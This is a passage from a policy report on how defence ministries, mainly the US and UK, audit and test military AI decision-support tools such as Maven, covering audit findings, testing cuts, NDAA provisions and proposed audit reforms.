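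Officials in the AI office and the chief information officer's office agreed that the missing policy had caused confusion about who did what. The evaluators concluded that the Department might not be getting the full benefit of AI, but they did not measure any lost benefit. Their evidence supports the finding that documents were late much better than it supports this conclusion.

The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it sent the inspector general a newly approved implementation plan, which was enough to close one of them. The other stayed open until the office could show that it had published the directive and the instruction, with the main AI terms defined.

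It was apparently still open in June 2026, when DoW OIG announced the follow-up evaluation and listed this report among five with unfinished recommendations. GAO's October report cites a directive that defines the AI office's role, so the missing document is probably the instruction. Of the other four reports, two are about quantum technologies and two are classified. One of the classified reports covers language technology in the intelligence agencies, and the other is the joint evaluation of Maven.

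The follow-up is meant to establish the status of the recommendations. Evaluators plan to work at the offices for research, personnel and information technology and at the geospatial agency, and may add others. The initial list includes no combatant command, so the evaluators may find that an agency has written every document it promised without learning whether targeting officers work any differently.

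### Recommendations that remain open

The Department seems to produce documents more easily than it changes its staffing. After an earlier audit of the Department's AI strategy, GAO marked one recommendation as met because the AI office had described a process for reviewing the strategy every year, in implementation guidance it shared in March 2024. Three months later, the inspector general found the strategy's implementation plan still in draft. The guidance and the plan may have been separate documents, or GAO may have accepted a draft. Either way, GAO can mark a recommendation as met when officials have only described a process, so an auditor would still have to check that they follow it.

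Recommendations about the workforce have stayed open longer. In another audit, GAO told the Department to define its AI workforce and set a timeline for identifying everyone in it. Without that, the Department cannot easily say how many of its people could test or oversee AI. The Department partially agreed to the timeline and promised to assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO has suggested that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and on collaboration.

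GAO's April 2026 audit of AI purchases found that the Department of Defense and three civilian agencies did not plan to collect lessons from those purchases, because their policies did not require it. The next buyer might therefore never learn of useful contract terms on data rights or testing. All four agencies agreed to change their policies, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

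### Cuts to operational testing

Operational testers watch people use a system, so they can produce evidence that policy audits lack. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees their work across the US Department of Defense. Congress created the office in 1983 after several weapons had failed in tests or combat.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's central testing office to reduce its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the reduction at nearly 100 civilian posts. The military services have their own test teams, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, so testing did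 not stop. The central office's role is to assess weapons independently of the service that wants them.

GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some were overseeing programmes outside their expertise. An expert in missile tests, for example, may not notice that a trial of a vehicle detector uses too few images of towns. According to Legis1, the office was analysing its workforce and workload as of June 2026.

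Oversight of fast-track programmes is especially limited. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes that skip some of the usual acquisition steps. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more of them.

The number of programmes that lost oversight altogether is less clear. The advocacy group POGO reports that the office cut its list from 251 programmes to 152, while DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives 173 systems at the end of September 2025. The figures may refer to different dates or ways of counting. According to the annual report, a review merged some entries and kept others only for tests of how weapons and vehicles withstand or cause damage. Some of the fall may therefore come from reorganising the list, but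 programmes did leave it. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* says the Army's new rifle lost its operational testing oversight.

In the office's annual report, its acting head, Carroll Quade, defends a more integrated approach to testing, in which testers use data from every stage of a system's life, including the supplier's tests and early use by troops, to avoid duplication and find faults sooner. The office also wants programmes to build diagnostics into their software. Both ideas could help auditors of decision-support systems, who need records from daily use. But if testers rely more on suppliers' data while their own staff shrinks, they will be less able to check that data independently.

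The annual report treats AI mainly as a future challenge. It says that test ranges must be able to imitate enemies that use AI, and that the workforce needs the expertise to test it. It also says that testers should measure usability, workload, fatigue and frustration as AI spreads, and that surveys are often the only way to measure them. Surveys can show that an officer is tired, but an auditor would need to plant errors or later check the labels against ground truth to find out whether tiredness makes the officer accept more wrong ones.

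The office's reports on individual programmes include chapters on older command-and-control software and the Air Force's battle management system, but none on Maven. The fiscal year ended six months before Maven became a program of record, so a later report may include it.

The published results for other systems show how much testing can reveal, and how much it can leave undecided:

| Result for fiscal 2025 | Number |
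|---|---|
| Evaluations in which the office judged the testing adequate | 16 of 26 |
| Systems it judged operationally effective | 4 of 11 |
| System reports without enough data for at least one full judgement | 10 of 28 |

The office judged 4 of 11 systems effective in fiscal 2025, or 36 per cent, compared with 89 of 167, or 53 per cent, in the previous nine years. This does not show that new systems have become worse, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2025 figure runs from about 11 to 69 per cent. The lack of data is a more useful warning, because it arose in early fielding and early operational testing, and the Department plans to put new AI models into use within 30 days of their release.

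The office's work has also become harder for the public to see. POGO says that on 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports, and that opening its current list of programmes now requires an official access card. The Department called the removal "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. POGO replies that the law requires an unclassified annual report, published online. In mid-August the old reports were still on the website for anyone who knew their addresses, which limited both the public's loss of access and any gain in security.

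### Britain's assessment of itself

In Britain, the main public account of military AI governance comes from the officials responsible for it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from Responsible AI Senior Officers in 17 organisations, including the Army and the maker of nuclear warheads. Each officer makes sure their organisation has suitable rules, training and ways to raise concerns, but is not responsible for technical delivery or for the assurance of individual systems.

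The report measures organisational maturity and describes it as "at a formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Most said they understood where they used AI, and a minority said they did not yet use it. In all the statements, the most significant challenge was a shortage of qualified and experienced people. The officers also found it hard to turn general policy into instructions for a particular use, and wanted more consistent contract terms.

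These admissions are credible because the officers had little reason to invent them. The favourable findings are harder to judge. For example, the report says that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity in each organisation, but it gives no measure of either. It also doesn't give the number of AI systems, their error rates or the number of incidents. It describes most results as applying to "several" or "most" organisations, so readers next year will struggle to tell whether anything has improved.

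JSP 936 requires each officer's statement to be backed by auditable evidence, but *Laying the Groundwork* mentions no independent audit of that evidence. An outside auditor could choose a few statements at random and trace each claim to its source. If the Army said that its staff understood their AI tools, the auditor could ask for training records and interview some users.

The ministry receives outside criticism from its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes academics, company representatives and members of civil society. The panel has met at least 10 times and has reviewed draft policies and real cases. It can question the ministry's reasoning, but advising on policy is different from checking records of how staff apply it.

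Parliament also cannot tell from the published text which changes the ministry has agreed to make, or by when, because the report does not list its recommendations. Under the report's plan, two central AI teams will work with the senior officers to prioritise them.

### How European auditors examine civilian AI

European audit offices have shown how independent auditors can compare governments' use of AI, though mainly for civilian purposes. *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), from EUROSAI, the regional organisation of supreme audit institutions, covers 12 countries. Israel's State Comptroller coordinated the audit, and participants included France, Italy, Poland and Switzerland. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the auditors used a common set of more than 92 questions on nine topics, including budgets, regulation, security, data and staff.

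The questions called for yes-or-no answers, figures or explanations. This let the auditors compare countries with different institutions, though not every audit office got an answer to every question. It also made much of the comparison depend on what governments reported about themselves.

All the countries had a body responsible for AI oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Fewer than half reported a clearly defined AI budget, which makes it hard to work out what a system costs, let alone whether it is worth the money. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts.

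The findings most relevant to military auditors concern government projects. Many countries reported higher productivity but did not consistently build monitoring and evaluation into their projects. They measured efficiency more than service quality, model performance or risk. The auditors concluded that governments were introducing AI faster than they could prove or compare its impact. Public claims about Maven also focus on speed and volume.

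None of the parallel audit's nine topics concerns defence, and the summary gives no findings about a defence ministry. The titles of the French and Israeli audits attached to the report refer to national AI strategies and national preparedness, not military systems. The parallel audit is therefore useful as a method but not as evidence of how these countries' armed forces use AI.

### Policies, staff and inventories

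Sorted by subject, the public findings cover the institutions around military AI much better than the decisions people make with it:

| Subject | What auditors or officials reported | Evidence still missing from the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and roles | A late directive, a council without a charter, and British policy that is hard to apply to particular uses | Whether officers follow the policy when they approve a target |
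| Staff | Seven vacant posts out of 10, overloaded testers and a British skills shortage | Which faults went unnoticed because of the shortages |
| Inventories | 378 US use cases, and probably more | How many decisions each system influences |
| Data | Weak controls over the data entering Advana | How many decisions relied on wrong data |
| Performance | Four of 11 tested systems judged effective | An operational test of Maven with its users |

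None of these public audits measured how often officers accepted a decision-support system's errors or compared officers' decisions with those they would have made using older methods. The classified Maven evaluation may contain such evidence, but its public summary does not.

The nearest example of a judgement about added value comes from a civilian agency. According to Biometric Update, the US Department of Veterans Affairs retired a suicide prevention tool in January 2023 because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. A defence ministry should make the same comparison before it renews a targeting contract. But the department's officials made the judgement themselves and did not document the lessons, so other agencies cannot easily learn from it.

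Auditors have good reasons to begin with policy and staff. They can check a directive against its deadline, but to assess targeting decisions they need classified records, ground truth and an agreed standard of performance. A ministry that has not decided who is responsible for AI will also struggle to act on a finding about the software's error rate. But use of the software can grow much faster than policy develops. The number of Maven users roughly doubled in the first nine months of 2026, while the inspector general's 2024 recommendation on AI policy was apparently still open.

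## Reforming internal audit and assurance in defence ministries

To get the missing evidence about targeting decisions, ministries will have to change who audits their software and what those auditors have to work with. Seven reforms would do most of this:

| Reform | Owner | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete register of AI systems | Chief information officer | Staff time to find systems and update entries | Auditors find a tool in use that has no entry |
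| Auditors who report outside the adopting office | Minister | Little money, but the AI office loses control over criticism | The official who delivers a system can edit or delay the report |
| Mixed teams of auditors, data scientists, operators and lawyers | Head of internal audit | Salaries for scarce specialists | Reports discuss policies and contain no error rates |
| Cleared test facilities and protected test data | Head of testing | Secure computers and labelled data | The ministry has only the supplier's results |
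| A baseline measured before the old system retires | The command that uses it, with a method the testers set | Several weeks of analysts' time | Nobody knows the old error rate |
| Power to require a pause or a restriction | Minister grants it, head of audit uses it | Lost use of a tool that may be sound | Officials override every notice |
| Tracked follow-up of recommendations | Head of internal audit | One or two permanent posts | Recommendations close when somebody writes a document |

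The reforms are listed in this order because some depend on others. Auditors need a register before they can choose what to examine, and specialists hired into the AI office would be judging their own colleagues. The exception is that a ministry planning to retire an old system this year should measure its baseline first, because nobody can measure the system after it has been switched off.

### A register that auditors can test

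Each register entry should give the system's purpose, users, current version, data feeds, approving official and last test, and name the other systems that receive its output. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), panel members warned that tools used well before a targeting decision can have an "invisible" but significant influence on it. They suggested that future doctrine look at how to track the many small actions that AI has informed. The register should therefore cover these earlier tools as well as targeting tools, including, for example, software used to direct drone surveillance.

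A ministry can keep the register complete by refusing network access to any system without an entry. Auditors can then test the register by looking up 20 AI tools that they see in use. If three are missing, between 3 and 38 per cent of the AI tools in use across the ministry could be unregistered. That result is enough to show that the register needs correcting, but the range is too wide to show how many entries are missing.

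### Moving the auditors out of the AI office

The US Department of Defense has placed its central AI office under three different officials since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It began as a joint centre under the chief information officer. Its successor, the office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer, reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved that office under the under secretary for research and engineering.

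Feinberg's stated aims were to deliver AI faster, connect research more closely with operations, clarify who looks after the main platforms and streamline oversight. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the joint centre, said the move signalled to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters replied that it would create a "powerful innovation engine". The Congressional Research Service calls the move in effect a demotion and notes that Congress could ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the Department's use of AI. Congress has intervened in a similar case. It made the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, report to the defence secretary after officials reportedly complained that reporting to the research chief had limited the unit's influence.

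Shanahan and the supporters disagree about which position would best help the office spread AI. For audit, the office's work matters more than its position, because it has promoted or built AI systems in all three positions. Returning it to the deputy secretary might increase its influence but would not make it independent, since Feinberg also ordered Maven's expansion.

Feinberg's memo of 9 March 2026, which made Maven a permanent programme, shows the problem. He wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. The memo set almost two dozen tasks due by the end of September, including moving Maven's administration and oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to a Maven office under the Chief Digital and AI Officer. DefenseScoop's account of the memo mentions no specific test, pass mark or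 independent evaluator. Since the research chief also authorises Maven's use, one chain of command now delivers, oversees and approves the system.

Permanent status could still help an auditor, because a programme with its own budget line can pay for tests. The auditor should ask the Maven office for the promised standards, the dates of the tests and the name of the official accountable for the results. If the office cannot supply them, the auditor should record that as a finding.

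Kane and Chaudhry propose a separate priority project for staff, computing, data and evaluation, led by someone from the Department's Responsible AI Office. The project would have its own budget authority, and the research chief would review its progress every month. This could bring money and attention quickly, but the leader would still work for the official responsible for delivering Maven. The project could build the capacity to test, but the auditors who judge the results should report to a head of internal audit who answers to the minister and has a right to address parliament's auditor directly. The US inspector general already has most of this independence and mainly lacks specialists.

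### Central team or service auditors

Suppose a ministry can find six data scientists who hold the necessary clearances. If the army, navy and air force each hire two, one illness or resignation halves a team. A central team of six can assign three people to one difficult audit.

Several services often share software that influences the use of force. The central team should lead audits of this software and borrow service auditors to collect evidence from the units they know. Service agencies can audit other software, such as supply forecasting tools, using the same definitions of error so that the results are comparable.

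Operators on loan to the audit team need particular protection because, after a couple of years, they return to a service whose commanders the team may have criticised. The head of audit, rather than the home service, should write their performance reports during the loan. No operator should audit a unit in which they recently served.

### In-house or outside laboratories

A ministry's own laboratory can obtain operational data quickly, but the minister can shrink it at short notice. Kane and Chaudhry write that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon's central testing office seven days to cut about half its staff. They want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, and name MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as places that already do classified evaluations.

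Funding from Congress would make an outside laboratory harder for the Department to cut, but the laboratory would still depend on the Department for data and further work. It would make sense for the ministry to own the test data and methods and for an outside laboratory to run the tests. A second laboratory could repeat a random tenth of the tests to discourage lenient scoring.

The work has to start early. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a security clearance takes most of a year, and the Department's own computing facilities need six to 18 months for accreditation, or more than two years if they are classified or complex. A ministry that waits for a new facility can't audit in the meantime, so it should begin by renting time in one that is already approved.

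The ministry also needs to protect test data from its own developers. A shared AI sandbox (an isolated computing environment for experiments) is convenient for running tests, but staff may also train models there. The testers should keep the test images in a separate store and record everyone who opens it.

### Measuring the old system before it goes

A baseline is cheap compared with the cost of not having one. Suppose the old process is about 84 per cent accurate and the ministry wants to know the figure to within four percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. It needs about:

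1.96² × 0.84 × 0.16 / 0.04² ≈ 323 cases

If two analysts independently spend 30 minutes on each case, each needs about 160 hours, or a little over four working weeks. If they disagree on 12 per cent of cases, a third analyst needs about 20 hours to settle them.

The ministry should require a signed baseline before it retires the old tools. Programme managers will object that this means paying for both systems for longer. That is a fair complaint if the old system is insecure or breaking down, in which case the testers can save a set of past cases and keep a few people who know how to work through them. If the old system is already gone, the report should describe any reconstructed baseline as an estimate.

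### Fixed gates or continuous review

With a fixed gate, nobody may use a new version of the system until it passes a test. Under continuous review, the command uses the new version immediately and checks samples of its output for errors. The right choice depends largely on how quickly those checks would reveal a bad version.

Imagine a command that handles 340 targets a day and a test that delays every update by five days. If an update would have lowered the error rate by two percentage points, the delay causes 34 wrong nominations that the command could have avoided. If it would have raised the error rate from 10 to 15 per cent, releasing it untested causes about 390 before weekly samples of 200 outputs raise an alarm. Let *p* be the share of updates that are bad. The test prevents more errors than it causes if:

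390*p* > 34(1 − *p*)

This is true when *p* is above about 8 per cent. If the command instead checks 200 outputs every day, a bad update causes only about 55 extra wrong nominations, so *p* must be above about 38 per cent for the test to be worthwhile. Both thresholds assume that the test catches every bad update and that reviewers learn the truth quickly.

Gates therefore become less necessary as monitoring improves. A ministry that wants to release models within 30 days should hire reviewers before it removes the gates. It should keep a gate for a tool's first operational use and for any change that affects targets near civilians, where an average count of errors understates the harm.

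### The power to require a pause

Auditors normally make recommendations, and managers decide whether to act on them. This process is too slow if an audit finds that a tool is mislabelling occupied houses during a campaign. The head of audit should be able to issue a notice that takes effect after, say, 48 hours unless a named senior official overrides it in writing. The minister and a cleared parliamentary committee should receive both the notice and the reasons for any override. Commanders would still make the final decision, but they could not ignore the finding without the minister and committee knowing.

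A restriction is often safer than a pause. In this invented example, a tool is worse than the old process in towns and better elsewhere:

| | Error rate in towns | Error rate elsewhere | Wrong among 100 town and 900 other nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool everywhere | 15% | 3% | 42 |
| Old process everywhere | 8% | 8% | 80 |
| Old process in towns, tool elsewhere | 8% | 3% | 35 |

A complete pause would almost double the number of wrong nominations. Restricting the tool to open country would reduce that number, provided that the command still has people who can do the work without it.

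The auditor should state what is wrong, let the ministry propose a fix, and then check whether the fix worked. Officials should also count the notices and overrides. If the auditors issue no notices for several years, the systems may be excellent, or the auditors may be afraid to issue them.

### Following recommendations to a result

Every recommendation needs an owner, a deadline and a description of the evidence required to close it. If auditors find that officers accept 70 per cent of planted errors and recommend better training, the recommendation should stay open until officers in a repeat exercise accept far fewer. New training slides would not be enough to close it, because they do not show whether officers have improved.

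A closure rate can mislead in the same way. A ministry that has closed 18 of 20 recommendations can report 90 per cent, even if the two still open concern the error rate and the no-strike map. The head of audit should report the most serious open recommendations by age and send overdue ones to parliament. Legislators may be receptive. POGO (2026) made long-outstanding GAO recommendations one of its eight priorities for the 2027 US defence bill.

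### What Congress has enacted

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual US law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. The version for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, created three bodies that could support these reforms:

| Body | Task | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation team | Write a standard framework for assessing AI models | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, assessment of major systems by 1 January 2028 |
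| Sandbox task force | Coordinate isolated environments for trying out AI | Task force by 1 April 2026, briefing to Congress by 1 August 2026 |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Plan for AI more advanced than any in existence, including human override | Committee by 1 April 2026, public report by 31 January 2027 |

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August 2026 that the Department had established none of the three. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign of the steering committee by the end of June, but pointed out that the Department did not have to announce it. It should be easier to check whether the evaluation team exists, because the law requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of the team's creation.

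The team responsible for the assessment framework under the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) has the most to offer an auditor. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, test procedures, ethical principles and security. The team may add other elements, but the section does not require a comparison with older methods or an assessment of the effect on users' decisions.

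The law also makes the Chief Digital and AI Officer head of the team. Since the Maven memo, that officer's organisation has been due to take over Maven, so the officer would write the standard for assessing a system their own organisation runs. The required members include the research chief and the services' senior purchasing officials, but not the director of operational testing. The defence secretary may add members without a new law and could start with that director.

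Coverage is also weak, because a system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. Maven meets that threshold with more than 100,000 users, but a specialised tool that 40 officers use to nominate targets would not, even though its errors could kill more people than those of a personnel database. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful systems with few users. They also note that the law sets no minimum performance standard and allows two years for the first assessments, during which suppliers will release many new models.

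The other two bodies are less directly useful. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025) is mainly meant to help staff of every skill level experiment with AI, though evaluators could use the same environments. The steering committee has senior members but, as Basumallik and colleagues observe, no dedicated staff or budget. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires only quarterly meetings and dissolves the committee at the end of 2027.

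Congress also barred the defence secretary from eliminating certain teams that simulate cyberattacks in operational tests without first sending Congress a certification (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). A similar rule for AI testers would make sudden cuts harder.

### What the 2027 bill proposes

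The 2027 provisions are proposals. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, but a motion to bring the Senate committee's version to the floor failed. Negotiators then produced a compromise bill, dated 8 December, that would authorise $1.141 trillion, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

A House subcommittee draft from May contains the most relevant ideas, in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*:

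- **Policy for decision support.** Within a year, the Department would have to update its rules for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about force. The rules would cover auditability, testing, human training and periodic review. Twice a year, Congress would learn which systems the Department had approved, restricted or suspended.
- **Incident reports.** Staff and contractors could report failures and near misses without punishment. In the most serious cases, officials would have to confirm that any planned safeguards were in place before operational use continued.
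- **Fast deployment with a registry.** The Department would aim to deploy new models on shared AI platforms within 30 days of public release, and would track their versions and performance. Software built for a single mission would fall outside this registry.

The first of these would largely settle whether policy written for autonomous weapons also applies to software that only advises. The incident programme would provide a form of the power to pause. However, the defence secretary would choose the official in charge, and the draft does not require that official to be independent of the office that adopted the system.

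The Senate committee's version would require an incident repository and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that the systems it covers work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The office could do little additional testing under the Pentagon's budget request, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would cut its funding by two-thirds.

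The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has sections on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The section on reports matters because the office removed links to 25 years of them. The text also keeps the House's plan for a directory of test facilities and regional test hubs, which could help auditors find a cleared laboratory. Another section would revise the alternative testing route that Congress created in the 2026 act. Auditors should check the enacted text before using any of the 2027 proposals as criteria.

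Passing a law may not be enough. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that lawmakers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers they gave it in recent years. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth to request a briefing on plans for the steering committee. Basumallik and colleagues think sustained interest from even one member of Congress could make the committee more likely to succeed.

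### Objections to more audit

Most audit work does not delay adoption. Auditors can sample old records while the software runs, and an exercise with 1,000 reviews, at 90 seconds each, takes 20 officers 75 minutes apiece. Only a test before release delays adoption, and a ministry can estimate whether that delay is worthwhile. Delay matters to the Department, whose January strategy states that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Kane and Chaudhry reply that testing speeds adoption, because commanders field tools they trust and officers bypass tools they don't. Maven is evidence against that reply, since its users doubled in nine months without any published test of how it affects their decisions.

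Audits can expose secrets. Cleared auditors can work inside secure facilities and publish a careful summary, but a register of every system and its known weaknesses would be a valuable target for spies. The ministry should keep the list of systems separate from the list of faults and limit who can see both. Withholding information can also lead to speculation. When DefenseScoop asked about the Maven transition, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security. A former senior defence official told the publication that people were making assumptions about autonomous weapons because the administration had not explained how it uses AI responsibly.

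Auditing will duplicate testing if auditors repeat sound tests instead of checking a sample of them. Committees can also overlap. The Chief Digital and AI Officer would lead the evaluation team, chair the sandbox task force and sit on the steering committee, and many of the same offices would send people to more than one of these groups. A ministry should give existing testers more staff before it creates another committee.

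The hardest objection to answer is that audits make bad systems look acceptable, because a minister can quote a favourable sentence about one function as approval of a whole platform. Committees can also exist mainly to reassure a legislature, a risk that Basumallik and colleagues see in the steering committee. The auditor can reduce these risks by naming the version, command and dates on the first page, giving the opinion an expiry date and publicly correcting ministers who misquote it. If the ministry withholds essential evidence, the auditor should decline to give an opinion and explain why. These steps will not stop a determined minister from misusing an audit, but they give parliament statements from the auditor to cite in response.

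### A first-year plan for a mid-sized ministry

The following plan is illustrative, and all its numbers are assumptions. It is for a ministry with about 80 AI systems, 10 of which influence the use of force. One of those 10, a target-nomination tool, is replacing an older process that still works.

| Months | Main work | Permanent staff | Borrowed specialists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Issue the minister's order, stop the deletion of decision records, keep the old tools running, build the register and apply for clearances | 4 | 0 | An entry for every system that influences force |
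| 4–6 | Measure the old process, label protected test data and agree the criteria | 8 | 4 | A baseline with its margin of error |
| 7–9 | Audit the new tool with 300 sampled decisions and a planted-error exercise for 20 officers | 12 | 6 | Draft findings, and a restriction if one is needed |
| 10–12 | Obtain the ministry's reply, publish a summary and begin follow-up | 12 | 3 | A signed report, with an owner and a deadline for each recommendation |

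The 12 permanent staff would be five auditors, three data scientists, two operators on loan from the services, a lawyer and a manager for the register and follow-up. Most should already hold clearances, since new applicants might not receive theirs before the year ends. The borrowed specialists would come from a research centre that had no part in building or testing the tool.

The register would take about 70 working days if each of the 80 entries needs half a day and the 10 most important need three more days each. Over the year, the plan uses about nine staff-years from the permanent team and three from the borrowed specialists. At 120,000 euros per staff-year, this staffing would cost roughly 1.5 million euros, excluding secure computers and the time of officers and analysts in the commands.

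Britain's experience suggests allowing extra time for reorganisation. In December 2025 the head of the UK ministry's AI policy unit told its ethics panel that the main changes in a wider defence reform were in place but detailed working relationships were still settling. The panel had last met in February, its future chair was unconfirmed, and its members asked to meet more often. A new audit team could lose months in the same way if nobody knows which official must answer its letters. The minister's order should therefore name that official.

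If only half the staff arrive, the ministry should limit the audit to one command and postpone the register entries for office software until the following year. It should still measure the old process in months 4 to 6, because that process may no longer exist by then.
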